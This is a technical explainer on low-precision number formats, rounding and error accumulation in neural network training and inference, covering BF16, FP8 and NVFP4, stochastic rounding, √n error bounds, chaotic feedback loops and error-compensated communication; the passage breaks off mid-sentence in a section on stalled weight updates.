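# Approximate arithmetic in neural networks: whether errors compound, whether training converges, and how to check the result

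## Number formats, rounding, and where approximation enters a neural network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output such as a prediction of the next word. Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly, so almost every step rounds something. Deep learning traditionally used 32 bits per number, but developers have since moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits because shorter numbers take up less memory and a chip can multiply more of them per second. Peak speed on NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips is six times higher in the 4-bit format NVFP4 than in the 16-bit format BF16, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, an engineering account from November 2026.

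Approximate arithmetic makes each operation less accurate, and a network repeats its operations over dozens of layers, thousands of generated words and a very large number of training steps. Whether the errors cancel or build up, and whether an engineer can predict which, depends on what the machine rounds, when, and by which rule.

### How a computer stores a number

Floating-point storage is scientific notation in base two. A number consists of a sign, an exponent, and the significant digits that follow a leading 1 (the fraction, or mantissa):

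value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. To store 0.1, the computer writes it as 1.6 × 2^-4. The seven fraction bits can only express multiples of 1/128, and the fraction here, 0.6, lies between 76/128 and 77/128. Since 77/128 is closer, BF16 stores 0.10009765625 instead of 0.1.

A format's fraction bits determine its precision, and its exponent bits determine its range. The gap between adjacent representable numbers, called the spacing or one ulp ("unit in the last place"), doubles at every power of two. In BF16 the gap is 1/128 for numbers between 1 and 2, but 2 for numbers between 256 and 512, so BF16 cannot represent 257.

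Six formats cover most current practice:

| Format | Bits per number | Exponent and fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Smallest positive value at full precision | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 and 23 | 2^-23 ≈ 0.00000012 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 and 10 | 2^-10 ≈ 0.00098 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 and 7 | 2^-7 ≈ 0.0078 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
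| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 and 3 | 2^-3 = 0.125 | 0.016 | 448 |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 4 and 3, plus a scale per 32 numbers | 0.125 (scale of 1) | 0.016 × scale | 448 × scale |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2 and 1, plus a scale per 16 numbers | 0.5 (scale of 1) | 1 × scale | 6 × scale |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but split them differently between exponent and mantissa. FP16 is eight times more precise, while BF16 keeps the whole range of FP32. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) raised its maximum from 240 to 448 by using the codes that other formats reserve for infinity to represent ordinary numbers.

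Formats with eight bits or fewer have such a narrow range that software has to rescale a tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) before rounding it. Block-scaled formats rescale each small group of numbers separately. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines a block as k short elements P₁ to P_k and one shared scale X, where the i-th number is X × P_i. Each number takes up the element's bits plus its share of the scale's bits, which is 8 + 8/32 = 8.25 bits for MXFP8 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4.

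An NVFP4 element can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.75 and two of its neighbours are 0.10 and 0.03. The software picks the scale that maps the largest weight to 6, which is 0.75/6 = 0.125. Dividing the three weights by that scale gives 6, 0.8 and 0.24, which round to 6, 1 and 0. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0, so the largest weight is unchanged, the second is 25% too large, and the third is lost. The error on a number therefore depends on the other numbers in its block, which is not true of FP32 or BF16.

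This is also the reason for NVFP4's small blocks. MXFP4 shares each scale among 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. Rounding the scale up to a power of two can leave the codes 4 and 6 unused, according to NVIDIA's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). MXFP8 also has power-of-two scales, but the loss matters little there because E4M3 elements cover about 18 powers of two, while 4-bit elements cover fewer than four (Zhang, 2026, *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*). The industry standard for these formats (version 1.1.0, October 2026) includes MXFP4, but *MXCode* (2026) lists NVFP4 among the extensions still outside it.

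### Rounding, relative error and bias

The relative error of a stored number is the size of the error divided by the size of the true value. Under round-to-nearest, the usual rule, the computer takes the closest representable number, and in a tie it takes the neighbour whose last bit is 0. The error is then at most half a spacing. In relative terms that is about 0.000006% for FP32, 0.4% for BF16 and 6% for E4M3. Tang, Li and Zou (2026), in *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization*, write the property as

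|Q(x) − x| ≤ q|x|

where Q(x) is the rounded value and q halves with every extra fraction bit. They assume that no number falls outside the format's range. The assumption has some bite: the weight 0.03 above fell below what its block could express, and its relative error was 100%.

Stochastic rounding chooses at random whether to round up or down. If x lies between the adjacent representable numbers a and b, it is rounded up to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and otherwise down to a. For example, 1.002 lies between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125. Round-to-nearest always returns 1, while stochastic rounding returns 1.0078125 with probability 25.6% and 1 otherwise, so its average result is exactly 1.002. Individual errors can be larger, however, since rounding 1.002 up gives an error of 0.0058, nearly three times that of round-to-nearest.

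The bias of a rounding method is its average error, and a method with zero bias is unbiased. The bias depends on which values the average covers. For the single value 1.002, round-to-nearest has a bias of −0.002. For values spread evenly between 1 and 1.0078, its upward and downward errors cancel, so it counts as unbiased. *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) uses this kind of average, taken over every gap between neighbouring numbers. Stochastic rounding with good enough random numbers is unbiased for each value separately. This stronger property matters most when a program repeatedly rounds similar values.

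Real chips do not always use enough random bits for exact stochastic rounding. Converting FP32 to E4M3 discards 20 bits, so exact rounding probabilities require 20 random bits. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026) report in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* that AMD's MI300 uses 20 bits for this conversion and NVIDIA's Blackwell uses up to 16. With too few bits, the probabilities are slightly rounded, which can reintroduce a small bias.

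### Why the order of additions matters

Exact addition gives the same total in any order. Rounded addition does not. In BF16, 1 + 2^-8 lies exactly halfway between 1 and the next number, 1 + 2^-7. The tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 1. Adding another 2^-8 runs into the same tie, so

(1 + 2^-8) + 2^-8 = 1

If the computer adds the two small numbers first, they make 2^-7, which is one full spacing, and

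1 + (2^-8 + 2^-8) = 1.0078125

Both lines use the same rounding rule, and no step is random. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. In BF16, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is either 1.0078 or 1, depending on the order of addition, while FP32 gives the same bits both ways. Order can also change FP32 results, as in another of the paper's examples, where 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last digits in both formats.

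The order of addition matters in practice because programs don't always add in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the grouping can change with the number of GPUs, the chip model, or how many requests the machine handles at once.

### One training step

Training repeats four steps: run data through the network, measure the error in the output, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights slightly. The running example here is NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe, because it rounds in more places than most recipes do.

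The first operation is the forward pass. Most of its arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. The software stores the weights in FP32 and, before each multiplication, rounds a copy of them and the inputs to NVFP4, using round-to-nearest. The effect on the result depends on whether the rounding errors cancel or add up. For example, the three weights from before (0.75, 0.10 and 0.03) round to 0.75, 0.125 and 0. If the inputs are exactly 1, 1 and 1, the true sum is 0.88 and the rounded one is 0.875, because the two errors nearly cancel. If the inputs are exactly 1, 2 and −1, the errors add up, and the true sum is 0.92 while the rounded one is 1.00.

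The chip keeps the running sum at higher precision. Zhang cites measurements of roughly 13 to 14 fractional bits for FP8 sums on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 25 on the newer Blackwell, but knows of no published figure for the Blackwell instruction that handles MXFP8. The chip then rounds the result once more, to BF16 or FP32, as it leaves the layer.

The recipe uses BF16 or FP32 instead of 4 bits for the embeddings (which turn words into numbers), the normalization layers, the attention calculations that relate words to one another, and the output layer. For a model with 12 billion weights, NVIDIA also kept the first two and last eight blocks in BF16, about 16% of the linear layers.

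The next step is to calculate the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. NVIDIA's documentation for Transformer Engine, its software library for low-precision training, lists the loss calculation among the operations that need high precision throughout.

The backward pass then computes gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. This takes two more matrix multiplications per linear layer, one for the gradient of its inputs and one for the gradient of its weights, and the software rounds the matrices that go into both. The backward pass uses the transpose of the weight matrix, so if each row has its own scales in the forward pass and each column has its own in the backward pass, the same weight can round to two different values. The computed gradient is then the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that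 produced the loss. NVIDIA's recipe avoids this by scaling weights in 16-by-16 tiles, so that each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

For gradients, the recipe switches to stochastic rounding. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the backward pass averages over many words in a batch, which dilutes random errors, but a consistent error in one direction survives the averaging and can compound across layers and steps. In the forward pass, keeping each error small matters more, so round-to-nearest is the better choice. The lab's own recipe, for its model Inkling 2 Small, is more conservative with gradients. It uses NVFP4 in the forward pass of part of the network and MXFP8, with stochastic rounding, in the backward pass. It also compresses some of the numbers that GPUs send one another, which adds more rounding.

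FP16 also has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero. The standard remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before gradients are computed. This enlarges every gradient by the same factor, which is divided out before the weights are updated.

A large training run computes gradients on many GPUs and adds them together, which NVIDIA's recipe does in FP32. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the sum, as described above.

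Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the most common one, keeps two moving averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers just below 1 that set how slowly past gradients fade from the averages. Because the rule divides by the typical size of the gradient, a weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 moves about η per step, as does one whose gradient stays at 10. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as one matrix and keeps a single moving average M. A singular value decomposition factors M into U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds their strengths.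 Muon then drops S and steps by −η U Vᵀ, so every direction in the matrix gets a step of the same length.

The moving averages are also stored, so rounding them saves memory. The weights usually have a master copy in FP32. With only a BF16 copy, adding less than 0.0039 to a weight of 1 would leave it unchanged, because the sum would round back to 1 (called stalling).

### One step of text generation

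A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a forward pass over the text so far and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

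Inference has no loss, gradient or optimizer, so rounding enters in fewer places than in training. The weights may be rounded once, to 8 or 4 bits, before the program starts. Each layer's inputs and running sums are rounded at every step. Programs also cache intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and some compress that cache to fewer bits. The output layer is sensitive to the number format. When Zhang ran it in MXFP8, the scores became "not a number" values and the text degenerated, but the program finished without reporting an error. Keeping that layer in BF16 fixed the problem, though Zhang did not isolate the reason.

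A small numerical difference can change which token a model selects. Yuan and colleagues ran the same model on the same question under two system configurations, using BF16 and greedy decoding in both. Where the answers diverged, the first run assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while the second assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know". Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small the margin, so the two runs produced different words, and every later step started from a different text.

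### Approximations other than rounding

Rounding replaces numbers with nearby ones. Engineers also replace operations with cheaper ones that are sometimes wrong.

One way to approximate arithmetic is to use an approximate multiplier circuit. An exact circuit for two B-bit whole numbers multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and adds the results in 2B columns, as in long multiplication. A designer can approximate the single-bit products or the small adders that sum the columns (*TRAM*, 2026).

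*CircuitsDNA* (September 2026) reported tests of one such multiplier at several accuracy settings, each applied to a whole network after brief retraining. The multiplier used 10 to 21% less energy per multiplication than the exact unit, but the accuracy loss depended heavily on the network. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, lost 1.48 percentage points with a worst-case error of 5.5% per multiplication. The larger ResNet-50 lost 1.36 points with a worst-case error of only 0.1%. Both losses are relative to FP32. Exact 8-bit arithmetic alone stays within about a point of FP32, so the approximate circuit accounts for only part of these losses.

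*Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a way to predict such damage from the circuit's error statistics. For matrices of realistic size, the circuit's mean error distorts the result much more than the scatter around that mean, because a constant offset adds up over a sum of thousands of products while random errors largely cancel. Engineers use stochastic rounding for gradients to avoid the same kind of bias.

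Programs often need the k largest entries in a long list, such as the most probable next tokens. Approximate top-k selection finds them faster but may miss a few. Unlike a rounding error, which changes a value by some amount, a miss removes an entry from consideration, even if it is the most probable token. A faulty approximate top-k routine contributed to degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

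### Three senses of "predictable"

If "predictable" means that engineers can foresee the exact bits of a result, low-precision arithmetic is predictable in principle, because each rounding rule is deterministic once its inputs are fixed (including the random bits, for stochastic rounding). In practice, predicting the bits requires detailed knowledge of the machine. BF16 causes few problems. In *Golden Ruler*, Vasilev (2026) checked 21 boundary cases against Google's reference software and found the same bits in every one. Implementations of E4M3 differ more. Given the input 1000, which is beyond the format's maximum, some return 448 and others return "not a number", and version 1.0 of the industry standard permits both. The order of parallel sums can also change, and AMD and NVIDIA chips use different numbers of random bits, so few people can foresee the bits of a large computation unless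 they control the whole system.

They may instead mean that the error has a bound. For example, the inequality of Tang and colleagues guarantees that a BF16 number is within 0.4% of the true value, but not whether it is too high or too low. Bounds for whole networks are much harder to get and can be too loose to be useful.

Or they may mean that they can forecast average performance, such as a model's accuracy or its loss at the end of training. Such a forecast can be right even if nobody can predict any individual output.

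Predictable bits, a known worst-case error and a well-behaved average are separate guarantees, and none of them ensures the others. An approximate multiplier is a fixed circuit, so its output bits are predictable and its worst-case error is known, yet a multiplier with a 1% worst-case error lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points in ResNet-18 and by nearly 2 points in two small vision transformers. Stochastic rounding produces unpredictable bits, but its average is very well behaved. In text generation, a model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small reasoning model scored 50.4 in BF16, 50.6 in FP16 and 51.5 in FP32 on problems from the AMC mathematics competition, with 32 sampled answers per question. On the harder AIME problems the scores were 22.6, 20.1 and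 22.3, so FP16's extra precision over BF16 brought no consistent gain. Any of the three formats would do for measuring the model's average score, but reproducing a particular answer word for word is much harder.

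## When repeated errors die out, add up or grow

Once a step has made a rounding error, the next step takes the slightly wrong number as its input. How far the final result drifts from the exact one depends on the size of the new errors and on what each step does to the errors already there. The simplest model of this is a one-line recursion:

e(t+1) = λ · e(t) + δ

Here e(t) is the error after t steps, δ is the new error that each step adds, and λ is the factor by which each step multiplies the old error. A step can be one addition in a long sum, one layer, one generated token or one training update. In a real network, the error is a long list of numbers and λ varies from step to step, so no single λ describes it. The one-number version still explains why some repeated errors are harmless and others ruin the result.

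### Three cases

Suppose the starting value is exact, so e(0) = 0. The first step gives an error of δ, the second gives λδ + δ, and the third gives λ²δ + λδ + δ. After t steps,

e(t) = δ · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(t−1))

If λ is 1, every term in the bracket is 1 and the error is tδ. Otherwise the series adds up to δ(1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ). With δ = 0.001, the errors after 1,000 steps are:

| λ | Error if every new error is +0.001 | Typical error if the signs are random |
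|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 1.01 | about 2,100 | about 150 |

With λ = 0.9, the error is 0.0065 after 10 steps and levels off at 0.01. Each step removes a tenth of the old error and adds 0.001, so these changes cancel when the error reaches 0.01.

With λ = 1, nothing removes old errors. After 10,000 steps the error is 10 if all the new errors share a sign, but only about 0.1 if their signs are random, because most of them cancel. When the errors are independent and average zero, the average squared total grows by δ² per step, so the typical total after t steps is √t · δ.

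With λ = 1.01, the error doubles about every 70 steps. If the individual errors have random signs, the total is 14 times smaller than if they all have the same sign, but it grows by that factor in fewer than 300 steps.

Even in a contracting iteration, the error can level off very late and at a very high value if λ is close enough to 1. For example, in an optimizer's moving average with β₂ = 0.999, a steady rounding error of δ per step can build up to 1,000δ.

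For an approximate iteration that is heading for a solution, the contracting case gives convergence to a neighbourhood. The iteration gets within δ/(1 − λ) of the exact solution, and more steps don't bring it any closer. Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, proved a version of this for a transformer whose blocks carry out the updates of a known algorithm, one that searches for cause-and-effect graphs in data. If each exact update multiplies distances by at most λ, with λ below 1, and each rounded update is off by at most δ, then after L updates the distance to the solution is at most

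λ^L · B + δ(1 − λ^L)/(1 − λ)

where B bounds the starting distance. This makes it possible to work out the number of updates in advance. With λ = 0.9, δ = 0.001 and B = 1, 44 updates are enough to get within 0.02. No number of updates guarantees 0.005, because the radius of the neighbourhood is 0.01. Getting there takes a smaller δ, which means more precision.

λ is hard to determine. The theorem requires λ to stay below 1 throughout a region that the iteration never leaves. Roy and Karmakar wrote three tests for this condition and applied them to 270 regions around 90 states saved from real runs of the algorithm. None of the regions passed. After they optimized each state further, one of the tests passed for 46 of the 90 states. Where the condition held, six runs in 64-bit arithmetic reached their target accuracy of 10^-6 within the predicted number of updates.

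The same algorithm also contains a λ = 1 case. Besides the graph, it keeps a multiplier that sets the penalty for cycles. When the graph has no cycles, later updates don't correct errors in the multiplier, so an error of δ at each of L updates adds up to Lδ. Errors can therefore shrink in one part of a program while they add up in another.

In the expanding case, the computed path moves away from the exact one until the gap is about as large as the values themselves, and at that point the recursion no longer applies. The two paths may still have similar averages, but comparing them step by step is meaningless.

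### Why typical errors grow with √n

Long sums are the most common λ = 1 case in a network. Every output of a linear layer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and each addition can introduce a rounding error.

Numerical analysts write u for the largest relative error of one rounded operation, which is half the spacing just above 1. It is 2^-24 for FP32, 2^-11 for FP16 and 2^-8 for BF16. For a sum of n products x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, the classical bound is

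error ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

The bound holds as long as nu is below 1 and no number leaves the format's range. It requires no assumption about how the errors relate to one another, so it covers the case where every error is as large as possible and in the same direction.

That generality makes the bound nearly useless at low precision. In BF16, nu reaches 1 at n = 256, and beyond that the bound no longer limits the error. Even the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B represents each token by 896 numbers. Chips reduce the problem by keeping the running sum at higher precision, but networks also work in settings where the bound allows errors large enough to make the result meaningless.

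Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a bound that grows with √n. They assumed that the rounding errors are independent of one another and have a mean of zero. Then, to a good approximation,

error ≤ c · √n · u · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−c²/2), where c is a safety factor that the analyst chooses. For a million products in FP32, the classical bound allows an error of 6.3% of the sum of absolute values. The probabilistic bound with c = 6 allows 0.036%, and it holds with a probability of about 97% or more.

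Higham and Mary found in tests that c can be smaller than the theory requires. With c = 1, the bound held for all but one of 5,000 FP32 sums of products of random numbers between 0 and 1. In FP16 with n = 1,000, the classical bound could not guarantee a single correct digit, while the measured error was around 1%. They also factorized 1,139 matrices from real applications, a computation made up of many such sums. The bound failed for only two matrices with c = 1 and held for all of them with c = 2.26.

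*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) builds on this model to set error limits for programs that run on GPUs. It also notes that whole programs have errors that depend on one another, quantized formats, and library functions that don't round perfectly, which the bound for a single sum doesn't cover.

The assumptions can fail with round-to-nearest. Suppose a program keeps adding 0.1 to a running sum in BF16, which stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625. Between 2 and 4, the spacing between representable numbers is 0.015625, so the increment is about 6.4 spacings and every addition rounds it to 6. The sum therefore grows by 0.09375 each time, about 6% too little, and it grows by the same amount between 4 and 8. Between 8 and 32 it grows by 0.125 each time, about 25% too much. At 32 the spacing is 0.25. The increment is less than half of that, so every new total rounds back to 32. After a thousand additions, the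 program returns 32 instead of about 100.

This example breaks the assumptions in two ways. While the sum is growing, consecutive errors are identical, so they are not independent. Once it stalls, every error is negative, so their mean is not zero. Higham and Mary observed both in their tests. With constant inputs, the error grew faster than √n. With a hundred million random positive numbers in FP32, it grew like √n up to about a million terms and then much faster. In FP16 the same problem starts at about 10,000 terms.

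Stochastic rounding removes both problems. At 32, the example program would round 32.1 up to 32.25 with 40% probability and down to 32 otherwise, so the average increase is the correct 0.1. The rounding errors are not independent, because each one depends on the total that earlier errors produced. But Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that they have a weaker property called mean independence, which means that the next error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. That is enough for the √n bound, with u replaced by 2u because a single stochastic rounding can be off by a full spacing. For round-to-nearest, the √n bound remains a rule of thumb, as *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) puts it.

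Stochastic rounding is sometimes less accurate than round-to-nearest. When Connolly and colleagues summed products of random numbers between −1 and 1, the errors did not grow with n under either rule, and round-to-nearest was slightly more accurate. Rounding errors scale with the running sum, which stays small because the positive and negative terms offset each other. Higham and Mary proved in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* that data with a mean near zero allows a much smaller error bound than √n·u.

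### A language model fed its own output

Text generation repeats a much larger step than an addition, and its λ is hard to infer from the output. In ordinary generation, two runs that pick the same token continue from the same text, so a small numerical difference between them doesn't affect the words until it changes which token is picked.

Some newer methods skip that choice and feed back something continuous. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a simple version. A model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, then replaces that embedding in the next input. Nothing forces small differences back to zero, so the recursion applies directly.

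Jones varied two settings: the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the tokens, and the strength of a fixed vector added to the model's internal state. Under some settings the loop settled into a repeating cycle, and in one case the most probable tokens alternated between "is" and "it" indefinitely. Nearby states were drawn back into the same cycle, so this is a contracting case, and the cycle is a stable fixed point when only every second step is considered. Under other settings the loop was chaotic, with no repeating pattern, and nearby states moved apart exponentially on average. Most of the detailed work used Qwen2.5-0.5B in 64-bit arithmetic.

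To test the effect of rounding, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings twice each from the same starting point, changing only the batch layout (how many other computations the GPU handled alongside). This changes the shapes of the matrices and therefore the order of additions. Jones counted two runs as separated once they differed by more than 1%.

The two runs separated in 190 of the 192 chaotic settings and stayed together for all 1,500 steps in 182 of the 192 periodic ones. In a control experiment with fixed matrix shapes, every pair of runs was bitwise identical, so the rounding order caused the difference. Larger models behaved the same way. In Llama-3.3-70B, all 24 chaotic loops that Jones tested separated, and none of the 24 periodic ones did.

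The recursion also lets us estimate fairly well, from the growth rate, when two runs of a chaotic loop will separate, although the loop's exact path is unpredictable in practice. In one of Jones's scans, the median chaotic setting multiplied differences by about 1.35 per step, so a 64-bit rounding difference of about 10^-16 would take a little over 100 steps to reach 1%. Jones did a similar calculation for each chaotic pair, using its own growth rate, and found that the median pair separated after 0.91 times the expected number of steps.

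In BF16, by contrast, the runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including periodic ones. The recursion suggests that each step adds too much error for contraction to keep the runs together. A single BF16 rounding can be off by 0.4%, and one step of the loop passes through 24 layers with many roundings each, so two runs can easily differ by around 1% after one step. Contraction only keeps them within δ/(1 − λ) of each other. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5%, for example, that bound is 5%, which is above the 1% threshold. A large enough difference can also push a run out of the region where the loop contracts. When Jones displaced periodic loops in 64-bit arithmetic, more than 10% of them separated for displacements of 10^-9 and above, presumably because some runs settled into a different cycle.

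It is less clear how much this affects answers. Soft Thinking is a reasoning method that uses this kind of feedback, though with a growing context. Jones tested a short version of it on two-digit additions and found that changing the batch layout changed more than half of the answers at some temperatures, but the models often answered wrongly at those temperatures anyway. At a higher temperature, where the two models got 90 and 96 of 96 additions right, changing the layout changed no answers.

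One exploratory test shows that answers changed because errors carried over from step to step, not because any one error was large. Before every feedback step, Jones replaced the run's internal values with those of a reference run, so no rounding difference could pass to the next step. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, the share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8%.

### Measuring the errors and subtracting them

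Resetting to a reference run is useful in an experiment but pointless in practice, because it requires the reference. Error compensation takes less computation. The program measures each rounding error as it happens and subtracts it later. In *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026) recommend the classic form, compensated summation, as one remedy for stalled sums.

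It works on the BF16 sum that got stuck at 32. After each addition the program works out how much of the increment was lost and adds that to the next increment:

- The first addition returns 32 and loses 0.1, so the program carries 0.1 forward.
- The second adds 0.2 and rounds to 32.25, which is 0.05 too much, so the program carries −0.05.
- The third adds 0.05 and leaves the sum at 32.25, carrying 0.05.
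- The fourth adds 0.15 and rounds to 32.5, carrying −0.1.

The exact total is now 32.4, and the stored total is off by 0.1. However many additions follow in this range, the error will never exceed 0.125, which is half the spacing between adjacent representable values. Each step still rounds as coarsely as before, but the errors no longer accumulate.

*ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea across the layers of a language model. Each weight matrix in a large model is often split across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs must exchange and add these results before the next computation can start. They normally send 16-bit numbers. Echo sends 4-bit codes, adds them in high precision, and sends the sum back as 4-bit codes, so each number is rounded at most twice per exchange. For 1 GB messages, this took 4.3 milliseconds, compared with 9 for the standard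 16-bit exchange.

A transformer makes two such exchanges per layer, so a 28-layer model makes N = 56 per forward pass. The model adds each result, including its rounding error, to a running total called the hidden state, which passes from layer to layer. If each error is at most δ, their sum can reach Nδ, as in the λ = 1 case.

To measure the error, each GPU subtracts an equal share of the sum it got back from what it contributed. Added over all the GPUs, these differences equal the rounding error with its sign reversed. This takes no extra communication because each GPU already holds both numbers. Each GPU then adds a correction to its contribution at the next exchange.

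In the simplest version, each correction cancels the whole of the previous error, so after 56 exchanges the total contains only the last error. Echo spreads the correction out, using two moving averages of past differences. One fades slowly and tracks the part of the error that stays similar from layer to layer, and the other fades fast and tracks the rest. An error now takes about two exchanges to leave the total, and Xie and colleagues prove that the accumulated sum never exceeds about 2.1δ, however many layers the model has. At N = 56, that is 27 times smaller than the worst case without compensation. The proof requires only that each error is at most δ, so the errors need not be random or independent.

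The theorem assumes that the corrections eventually return every error in full. The corrections in the experiments returned only 75%, because the correction for a new layer is a guess based on earlier layers, and a full-strength correction overshoots when the errors change. The uncorrected quarter still accumulates, so the worst-case bound grows with depth again, and at N = 56 it is about 15.6δ instead of 2.1δ. For random errors, the typical total is about 2.2δ, compared with 7.5δ without compensation.

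Second, compensation affects the error that enters the hidden state but not λ. Later layers can still amplify that error. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that a trained network does not keep amplifying errors much faster than the hidden state grows, citing measurements that support this. They also construct a network that violates the assumption, in which even random errors grow exponentially with √N.

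Echo was tested on two models with 8 billion weights each, split over four GPUs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The accuracy column gives the average loss relative to 16-bit communication, in percentage points, over seven standard benchmarks.

| Communication | Llama-3-8B perplexity | Llama-3-8B accuracy loss | Qwen3-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B accuracy loss |
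|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.07 | 0 | 9.70 | 0 |
| 4-bit, no compensation | 6.73 | 3.46 | 10.45 | 2.33 |
| 4-bit, compensated | 6.36 | 1.66 | 9.80 | 0.39 |

Compensation removed about half of the accuracy loss in Llama and five sixths of it in Qwen. The size of each error also mattered. When Xie and colleagues kept the compensation but used a cruder 4-bit code that could not represent zero exactly, Llama's perplexity rose to 7.30, which was worse than with no compensation.

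The models lost more accuracy on long answers than on short ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solve in several hundred tokens, Llama's score fell from 49.8% to 46.2% and Qwen's from 82.5% to 80.1%, even with compensation. One wrong token early in a solution can make the rest wrong. Sending 8-bit numbers in the first half of the layers brought Llama back to 49.8% and Qwen to 81.7%, because errors there pass through the most later layers. This sends about 1.5 times as much data as using 4 bits everywhere.

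Xie and colleagues also trained a 0.6-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens with Echo in both the forward and the backward pass. Its final loss was 3.225, just under 0.9% higher than the 3.197 reached with 16-bit communication. But the 4-bit Echo run had a higher peak learning rate (3.5 × 10^-4 instead of 3.0 × 10^-4), and in shorter 4-bit runs the higher rate gave a lower loss. The gap at equal learning rates could therefore be larger.

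## Updates too small to change a stored number

The BF16 sum in the previous section stopped growing at 32 because each increment was less than half the gap between 32 and the next larger BF16 number. Training can fail in the same way, since every step adds a small update to a weight that may be thousands of times larger.

Suppose a program stores a weight of 1 in BF16, and the optimizer computes an increase of 0.003 at every step. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. The program adds 0.003, gets 1.003, and rounds it back to 1, because 0.003 is less than half the spacing between the two numbers (0.0039). The next step starts from 1 again and ends the same way, which is called stalling. After 100 steps the weight should be 1.3, but it is still 1.

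Whether an update changes a stored weight depends on the sizes of both the update and the weight. Between 0.5 and 1 the spacing is 0.0039, so an increase of 0.003 rounds up to a full spacing. A weight that starts at 0.5 and should grow by 0.003 per step therefore grows 30% too fast and reaches 1 after 128 steps. It then stops growing, because the spacing above 1 is twice as large and the sum rounds back to 1.

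Stochastic rounding moves the weight of 1 up by one spacing, 0.0078, with probability 0.003/0.0078 = 0.38 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After 100 steps the weight is 1.3 on average, with a typical deviation of about 0.04. The updates are lost on 62% of the steps, but the moves on the other steps are larger than 0.003 and make up for them on average.

### A fixed point of the arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged only when its gradient is zero, as it is at a minimum of the loss. A stalled weight has a nonzero gradient, and moving it would lower the loss, but rounding discards the update. An update of 0.003 leaves every BF16 number from 1 upward unchanged, so the weight's final value depends on where it started. A stalled weight and a converged one look the same in a training log, but repeating the step in FP32 moves only the stalled one.

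Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, worked out when this happens to gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times a fixed step size t. For each weight, take the power of two just above it, 2^e, and divide the rounded update by 2^e. Call the largest of these ratios τ. With round-to-nearest, all the weights stall if

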